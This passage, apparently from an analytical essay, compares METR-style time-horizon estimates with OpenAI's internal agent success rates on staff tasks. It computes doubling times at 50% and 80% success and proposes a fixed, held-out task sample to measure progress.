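A gap in level matters less if both measures grow at the same rate. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if both double every four months, real work would trail the test by about 20 months. But Naam says the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicts.

Two success rates published by OpenAI are enough to draw METR's kind of curve as a rough check, if each rate is placed at the middle of its time range on a logarithmic scale (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours).

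| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 18 months |

The same four percentages support both sides, depending on the success rate used. At 50% success, the doubling time on staff tasks is only somewhat longer than the 3.6 months METR estimates from version 2 of its suite, and just above that estimate's interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. At 80%, growth is very slow, as Naam found. Agents improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which flattened the curve of success against task length and limited the increase in the task length at which it crosses 80%.

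The 80% row is sensitive to small changes in the data because both success rates are well below 80%, so the curve has to be extrapolated far beyond them. If the 13% for March had been 14%, the 80% doubling time would have been about eight months instead of 18, while the 50% doubling time would have changed only from 5.0 months to 4.3. Naam's estimate is based on more data because he used OpenAI's monthly rates for more task lengths, but five months is a short period for judging an exponential trend.

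OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. If horizons double with every five points, they should have grown 3.8-fold between March and October. The 50% horizon on staff tasks grew about 2.6-fold, so growth was rapid, as the test-based forecast implied, but slower than forecast. The level at 50% success is still far off, since a nine-hour horizon at 80% would normally go with one of 36 to 54 hours at 50%, which is 16 to 24 times the two hours and 13 minutes in the table.

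Changes in delegation could explain the difference in growth or hide a larger one. OpenAI could remove this uncertainty by keeping a fixed sample of past tasks, with the files as they were at the time, and having every new model attempt all of them. Running METR's suite with the same models and scaffold would then show how well each test predicts success on the staff's work. The company would have to keep the sample out of its training data and replace it once the agents could do nearly everything in it.
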